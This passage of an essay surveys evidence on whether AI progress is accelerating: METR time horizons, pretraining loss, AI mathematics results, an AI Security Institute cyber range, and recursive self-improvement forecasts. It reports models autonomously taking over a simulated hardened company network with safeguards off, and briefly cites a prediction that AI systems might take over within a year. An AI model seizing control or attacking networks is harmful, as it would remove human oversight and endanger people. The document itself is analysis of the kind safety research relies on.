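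Real tasks are more complicated than this simple calculation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that many models made more mistakes per step as a task went on, partly because seeing their earlier errors made new ones more likely. Reasoning models were not affected by their earlier errors in this way. Models can also notice a mistake and go back to correct it, which the calculation leaves out.

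People who use the models describe something similar. Willison (2026) thought that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were incremental improvements but had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder programming problems became possible. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, an OpenAI researcher, says progress feels sudden partly because the tools built on the models became practically useful as the models made fewer errors at each step.

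Not every jump disappears when researchers change the scoring. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small networks many times, changing only the random numbers they started from. On some tasks, most networks either learned a general method or failed to, with few results in between. Larger networks had a better chance of learning it, and that chance rose gradually with size. But a laboratory that trained only one network at each size could see a sudden change from failure to success. Averaging over many runs would smooth out that jump, but changing the scoring would not.

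### METR's time horizons

METR based the most widely quoted measure of AI progress on task length. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, it had people do software and research tasks and paid them extra for speed or success. It defined each task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeeded. METR then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted an S-shaped curve of success against task length for each model. A model's time horizon is the task length at which, according to its curve, it succeeds half the time.

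GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists later ones:

| Model | Date | Time horizon (50% success) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

On these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, then about every three and a half months up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR's own estimate of the doubling time has also fallen. It was originally seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. For models from 2024 onwards, *METR Time Horizons* reports roughly three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. The record therefore looks like steady exponential growth that sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, with no single model far above the rest.

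The recent rate is very uncertain, because METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be nearly five months at the low end and only about two at the high end. The range is so wide because the model could do most of the tasks. Even the expanded set that METR (2026) introduced in January had few tasks that the newest models failed, which made it hard to find the limits of their ability. In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still warned that abilities were getting harder to measure.

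The data are loose enough to fit quite different curves, which can give completely different forecasts for the following year. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that METR's results did not support exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, and found that its steepest point had already passed. METR's tests cannot settle the dispute because models can now do nearly all of them, but progress on other measures has sped up since February.

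Critics object more to what the horizon measures than to its growth. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached a horizon of about 16 hours, Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. The arithmetic of the 50-step task supports him. If errors were equally likely at every moment, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would manage only five-hour tasks at 80% reliability and 70-minute tasks at 95%. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences.

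In October 2026, OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that take people two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. At 50% reliability, then, the agents could handle real tasks of only a few hours, whereas eight months earlier a model had managed 12-hour tasks on METR's tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap between tests and real work is widening.

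The same figures still show rapid growth. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long. The task length they could handle at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam is right about the level of performance, but the agents' performance on real work also improved as test scores rose.

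### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index depends less on any one set of tasks than METR's measure does. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to early 2026 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. Using the same approach, it found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a smaller amount, 40%, in October 2024. Both dates are approximate. April 2024 was five months before OpenAI released a reasoning model.

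To check that the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, part of the acceleration on the other measures reflects what the labs chose to train for. Many tests reward the same kinds of training, so agreement between two indices would then be weaker confirmation than it seems.

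The index cannot pick up small jumps. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that range equals about six months of progress. The range for LLaMA-13B, from early 2023, is 16 points wide.

Until late 2026, outsiders could apply the index only to released models. METR then studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that the abilities of Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of improvement before and after. He says the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

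In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user disagrees about the shape of METR's graph. After redrawing it in several ways, dprkay thinks the data fit a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Mythos was a new family of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus line, so a jump could have come from size alone. The graph has too few points to choose between one steeper line and a jump followed by a moderately steeper line, but progress accelerates in both versions.

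### The acceleration in pretraining loss

If compute grows by a constant factor each year, a scaling law implies that pretraining loss should fall by less and less. OpenAI's loss instead began to fall faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the 13 models for which OpenAI had published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

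In the nine months after the break, loss fell by about 0.12 at the new rate, whereas the old trend would have lowered it by less than 0.02. The extra drop, which came from several models, equals roughly four and a half years of progress at the old rate. That is well short of the ten years' worth that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

The old rate is also a poor baseline because it includes the long stall after GPT-4. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of around 0.04 a year, and the pace in 2026 is less than four times that.

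The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that catching up should be the default explanation. Brockman had described the model codenamed Spud, which appeared around the time of the break, as two years of research producing results all at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could use both the improvements it had accumulated and the computing power that had grown in the meantime.

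A shortage of chips fits this account. Transformer quoted an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Pretraining GPT-5 at the scale needed to continue the earlier trend might have used half of them for three months, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. But catching up does not explain everything, because Anthropic's models also improved faster in this period and Anthropic had no similar stall that we know of.

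Zvi reports a different concern, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this. Microsoft later ran its MAI-2 model on the same test with the same tokens and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6. This shows that a second company can use the measure, but it doesn't verify the older scores, which are the ones in doubt.

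### The wave of results in mathematics

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged the best models able to solve problems at about contest level, according to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026). In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August Astra solved ten major open problems. In September OpenAI's model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

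djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two had fallen in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. On this measure, half a year brought more than 34 years of progress at the old rate, which easily passes AI Impacts' ten-year standard if we treat the wave as one event. The fall in loss over roughly the same months was worth only four and a half.

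Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI wasn't just solving the problems that a lucky counterexample could settle.

The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, and they very roughly estimate that this computing power cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% of them.

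That success rate helps explain how smooth improvement could produce such a burst. Open problems vary in difficulty, and mathematicians had already solved most of those within human reach. An AI that is slightly worse than the best mathematicians therefore solves hardly any of the rest. Once it becomes slightly better at some kinds of proof, it can try thousands of problems in a few weeks and solve every one that needed only that much more skill, though most of the 4,000 were still too hard.

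Part of the burst also came from people starting to ask models for such proofs. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, users got two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove one of them, the existence of certain exotic groups. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that existing models could already find proofs that nobody had requested. But these users knew the problem had a solution, which is a considerable hint. OpenAI had also been testing its models on open problems for more than a year, and it reports that groundbreaking results began only with the model at 0.76. A lack of requests therefore cannot account for most of the change.

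### The hardest cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. In December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range imitates a company network with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model.

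The conditions were easier than in a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, both models had to do original security research to succeed.

The change from never succeeding to succeeding every time, which looks like the clearest jump in the record, may reflect a smaller underlying improvement. Taking over a network requires a long chain of steps, and one failure can end the attempt, so the result is all or nothing in the way Schaeffer and colleagues described. In the 50-step example, a model with a 0.90 chance of success per step would probably fail in any short series of attempts, while one at 0.999 would nearly always succeed. Easier ranges had also given some warning. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's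 smaller, weakly defended network. How far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed would show how large the underlying change was.

### A new idea, a crossed threshold or faster progress?

Mathematics and hacking both have thresholds, as the first transatlantic flight did, because a partial proof does not settle a conjecture and a partial intrusion does not take over a network. In both fields, weaker results came before the famous ones, as would be expected if AI abilities had improved steadily until they reached the threshold.

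But thresholds alone do not explain why models crossed so many of them within a few months. ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit, yet scores on it rose eightfold between GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September. Even without the squaring in its scoring formula, the gain is nearly threefold. When a single new model brings large gains in games, hacking and mathematics, some ability underlying all three has probably improved quickly.

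The loss figures support this. GPT-5.6's base model had a loss of about 0.82, and the mathematical breakthroughs began at about 0.76. OpenAI would have needed nearly three years to make that reduction at its 2022 to 2025 rate, but it needed less than five months at its 2026 rate. Abilities that might have appeared one at a time until 2029 could therefore arrive within a few months of each other, even if each still depended on the same loss as before.

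A new idea may also have contributed, though OpenAI has not explained in detail how it made GPT-6. But if Brockman's description of Spud is accurate, the acceleration began when two years of separate improvements came together in one model. A jump in ability would then be compatible with Altman's many medium-sized breakthroughs, or with a larger number of small ones.

OpenAI expects more abilities of this kind to emerge when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take around five or six months at the pace of 2026, or about three years at the earlier pace. Although OpenAI can estimate when it will reach those values, it does not know what the new abilities will be, and says that it may not be testing for them today.

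## Could gradual progress turn sudden once AI does AI research?

OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall faster in 2026, and the company attributed only a small part of this to help from AI. That part could grow, because if AI helps build a better model, that model can help more with the next one, and so on. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason to think that gradual progress could turn sudden without a big discovery.

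### From Good's machine to today's models

The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*).

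In Good's account, the explosion starts only when a machine beats people at everything. Yudkowsky's 2008 version also had a starting point, which he called criticality. But today's models already do part of AI research. They write code, run experiments and look for ways to make software faster. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 post, argues that a great deal of AI research is software engineering of this kind. It concludes that the automation of AI research is therefore unlikely to happen in one recognisable event, and that in some sense it has already begun.

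Small amounts of help can add up to a large effect. Suppose a lab finds a 1% improvement to its methods every week. A thousand of them would take nineteen years. If each improvement also sped up the research, so that the next one took 1% less time to find, the same thousand would take just under two years, even though each is still only 1%. The example is unrealistic because it leaves out everything that makes research harder as it goes on, and so the last improvement would take only 26 seconds.

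Byrnes also expects a very fast takeoff, but his route needs a new method first. The loop described here can run on present methods.

### How fast is a slow takeoff?

People have argued for years about how abrupt this would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suggested a definition of slow takeoff that can be checked against economic statistics. In his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

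Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. The four-year doubling in Christiano's slow takeoff would be well above the 10% growth that Nadella uses as his test for AGI, and it would come before a year of 100% growth.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows how little warning a slow takeoff could give. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles in one year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, raising the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from just over 1 to 100, so the total almost doubled, from about 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would complete that doubling. This counts as a slow takeoff, yet AI output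 goes from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

If AI output rose tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI output was only 12.5. World output would have grown by about 12% over the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. AI output grows smoothly in both cases, and the takeoff is fast in the second only because the curve is steeper.

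However, world output is a late signal, as it is in Nadella's test. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. This argument is reassuring about jobs but less so about safety, since a lab could have very dangerous systems before the growth figures changed.

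Christiano has since become much more worried about speed. In November 2026 he predicted very rapid progress very soon and thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. World output has grown by only about 13% over the past four years. If it now doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

### When does the loop speed up?

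Better AI gets more research done, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, compare these two effects using r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" here means everything that improves AI other than compute, including algorithms, data and the programs around a model.

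The simplest version of the calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that research effort rises in proportion to software quality, and that nothing gets lost when many copies work in parallel. To double software quality, the lab has to multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI is now twice as good, so the lab gets through twice as much work each month. Dividing the first number by the second gives the change in speed:

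*time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)*

The doublings speed up if r is greater than 1 and slow down if r is less than 1. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of the first four doublings (months) | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | All further doublings fit within about 41 months of the start |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | All further doublings fit within about 110 months of the start |
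| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | The pace never changes |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Progress keeps slowing down |

With r at 2, software quality doubles once in the first year, about 1.6 times in the second and about 3.5 times in the third. Someone who checked once a year would see progress speed up, but nothing extraordinary. The formula then predicts an unlimited number of doublings in the next five months. No real technology can do that, so r has to fall at some point. Still, progress could feel gradual for three years and sudden for the next few months, even if the same rule applied throughout.

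### What is r likely to be?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They started from data on how quickly AI research effort had grown and how much the software had improved. Then they adjusted for experiments needing compute and for AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous. They think there is about a 60% chance that r starts above 1.

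If r is 1.2, the loop is rather weak. Each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and after three years software would be improving less than one and a half times as fast as at the start. Davidson and Houlden still forecast very rapid progress, because they add an initial boost from handing the research over to AI. They imagine a lab that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. r only determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after that boost.

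They ran many simulations with different values and found about a 60% chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years' worth. A year's worth of progress means progress at the recent overall pace, with half coming from compute and half from software. The field took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to reach the reasoning model o3.

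The simulations suggest that thirty years of progress in one year is unlikely. Davidson and Houlden think it would take either 30 successive tenfold gains in efficiency or a major change of paradigm, and they consider the paradigm change likelier. They think the loop can make progress several times faster, perhaps ten times, without any great new idea, but that the most extreme speedups would probably need one. They don't model such an idea, or the opposite case, in which present methods stop yielding improvements soon after AI takes over the research. They call their analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

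### What could hold it back?

The most disputed limit is compute for experiments. A lab can't tell whether a training method works just by thinking about it, and a million automated researchers would soon have to queue for chips. Davidson and Houlden combine thinking and compute like this:

*research input = thinking^α × compute^(1−α)*

If α were one half and compute stayed fixed, 900 times as much thinking would count as 30 times as much research input. A shortage of chips would therefore make extra thinking less valuable, but never worthless. This result depends on an assumption about how far thinking can replace experiments, which Davidson and Houlden admit is important. If thinking couldn't replace experiments, more of it would eventually add nothing until the lab had more chips. Their simulations also hold compute constant after AI takes over research, though in reality it would probably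 keep growing.

Large groups also waste some of their effort, because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another's results. With fixed compute, this brings each doubling closer in length to the last. If the combined penalty halves the exponent in the formula, an r of 2 gives doublings of 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months instead of 12, 8.5 and 6. Progress still accelerates, but the full series of doublings takes over six years.

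Training takes time too. A lab can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten each run. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of the model in which labs do this, and their broad conclusion did not change.

Physical experiments are harder to speed up. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, simulated agents that look for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses but couldn't run each test any faster. An agent with perfect judgement needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick, as they are in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. In the slow setting, a very capable agent still finished nearly nine times as fast as an ordinary one, but a speedup of that size would only shorten several decades of work to several years.

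Luuk accepts that this limit largely doesn't apply to purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, so slow tests are a better argument against a sudden wave of new medicines or machines than against a sudden improvement in AI. Physical delays would matter for AI too if the labs had to wait for new chip factories.

Software improvements must also reach a limit eventually. Davidson and Houlden suppose that fully automated research begins with an AI trained on 10²⁸ operations, and estimate that its training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They estimate a total of 6 to 16 tenfold improvements if possible gains beyond the human level are included, though they admit this involves a lot of guesswork. In the model, r falls a little with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

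### Has the loop started at Anthropic?

METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and its staff spent eleven weeks looking for the cause using internal data and interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this estimate very uncertain.

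People still run the research. Staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR believes AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

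Estimates of how much AI helps vary widely with what people measure. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated what that increase would mean for research as a whole if the code was as good and as concise as before. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He adds that some of his colleagues disagree.

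So staff reported a twelvefold gain, the code grew eightfold, and the models improved about twice as fast. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. But we would expect some of this gap if coding is only one part of research and experiments still have to wait for chips. The gap is a reason to discount forecasts that assume AI progress speeds up as much as individual employees do.

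METR's own figure could be too high. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

Outsiders can't check much of this and have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which is a sensible reason to keep them private.

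### Why does Google DeepMind report something different?

In October, Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own work and found no significant one. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal index of AI capability rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

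In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International, in its headline for the story, credited recursive self-improvement with faster Gemini releases.

These two statements could both be true. The October report was about whether progress had accelerated, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining where the gains came from. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more research every year to keep up its old pace. AI could supply much of that extra research while the capability index kept rising at the same rate. This is what happens in the table when r is 1, where AI does all the research and every doubling still takes 12 months. A lab can also release models more often without improving them any faster.

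About seven weeks had also passed, and newer models may have helped more. Kavukcuoglu had a commercial reason to sound impressive, so a sentence in an interview shouldn't outweigh the lab's own measurements. Google DeepMind and Anthropic could also be at different stages, since a company that uses stronger coding agents, or reorganises its work around them sooner, would see the effect first.

### How the AI Futures Project came back to 2027

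The METR study had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. When the group published the scenario in April 2025, it treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding and take over its own development. By December 2025 it had moved its forecast for superintelligence to around 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates only slightly earlier in August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

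Less than three months later, they changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's results to mean that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and counting 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

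All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down a lot. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

They reached these dates in several ways. One method tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. If it keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further acceleration, it reaches the required level around July or September 2027. A second method extends the productivity gains reported by staff and gives mid-2028. The group's full model, which includes the feedback loop, gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November.

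So most of the change in their forecast comes from the faster pace that has already appeared, and doesn't depend on the loop getting any stronger. But the different methods are less independent than they might seem, because they rely heavily on data from one company. If METR's index overstates the progress at Anthropic, several of the dates will be too early.

Zvi thinks METR's result shouldn't have surprised people as much as it did, since the labs had been saying similar things for months. He points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher known for careful forecasts of this kind, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

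### Patel's argument from mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who had pressed Amodei in February about models that don't learn on the job, changed his mind in November. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his essay "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he wrote that AI could match the best human AI researchers within "a couple of years", or possibly months, as quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

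The speed of the change in mathematics was a major reason. As in mathematics, much of AI research is technical reasoning, a computer can score many of the results, and a lab can try thousands of ideas at once. OpenAI made the same comparison in November, when it wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

Yet testing an idea about AI takes much more computing than checking a proof. A computer can verify a proof with little computing, and the proof then holds at any scale. A training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The transformer's advantage and the mistake in Kaplan's rule both became clear only in bigger runs. If an AI produced ten thousand promising methods, its lab would not have nearly enough chips to test them all at full size.

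The comparison still works for the many small improvements that a lab can test with little computing power, such as faster code, cleaner data and better use of its chips. AI could also learn to predict from small experiments which ideas will work in large ones. Human researchers already try to do this, and Lifland and colleagues count it as part of research taste. If AI improves at this as quickly as it did at mathematics, the shortage of chips will matter much less.

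### Erdil's case for a longer wait

The researcher Ege Erdil took the other side in a debate that Patel published on November 27, "AI researchers debate what we should do next". Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Davidson and Houlden cite a 2025 essay in which Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that the software loop could continue beyond one tenfold gain in the efficiency of algorithms. Effective compute, which combines better software with more hardware, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a gain of that size would bring forward roughly one year of progress before the loop ran down. Progress would then depend again on chips, power stations and data, which take years to build or collect.

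The same essay argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work throughout the economy, not research. This fits a late date for full automation, because each kind of job has its own obstacles. It is a weaker argument against an early intelligence explosion inside a lab, which would only require AI to be good at AI research.

Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree about the odds, but both think an explosion before 2029 is a serious possibility. Erdil's 20% covers the roughly two years to the end of 2028, while the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% runs only to the end of 2027, so their disagreement is larger than the difference between the percentages.

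### Why the same facts give different dates

Observers disagree about what the growing use of AI in research means. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University, some saw full automation approaching, while others saw ordinary software tools getting better. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines.

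Forecasters disagree partly because they assume different values of r. A forecaster who thinks r is 2 sees METR's result as the start of an explosion, while one who thinks it is 0.5 sees a useful boost that will fade as the remaining improvements get harder. METR's study doesn't show who is right, because it measured the boost while people still did much of the research, and the formula describes what happens after AI has taken over that work.

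Other differences come from how people extend a short trend. In one of their calculations, Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up of 1.2 times for May 2026 along with the 1.7 for November. If the speed-up keeps gaining 0.5 every six months, it will reach 2.7 times by November 2027. But the part above 1 grew 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7, and if that growth rate continues, the speed-up will be about 9.6 times by then. Both projections fit the two estimates. Progress in 2027 would be somewhat faster than in 2026 under the first, but would reach close to a decade's worth a year by the end of 2027 under the second. If ideas or chips run short, the real figure could be lower than either.
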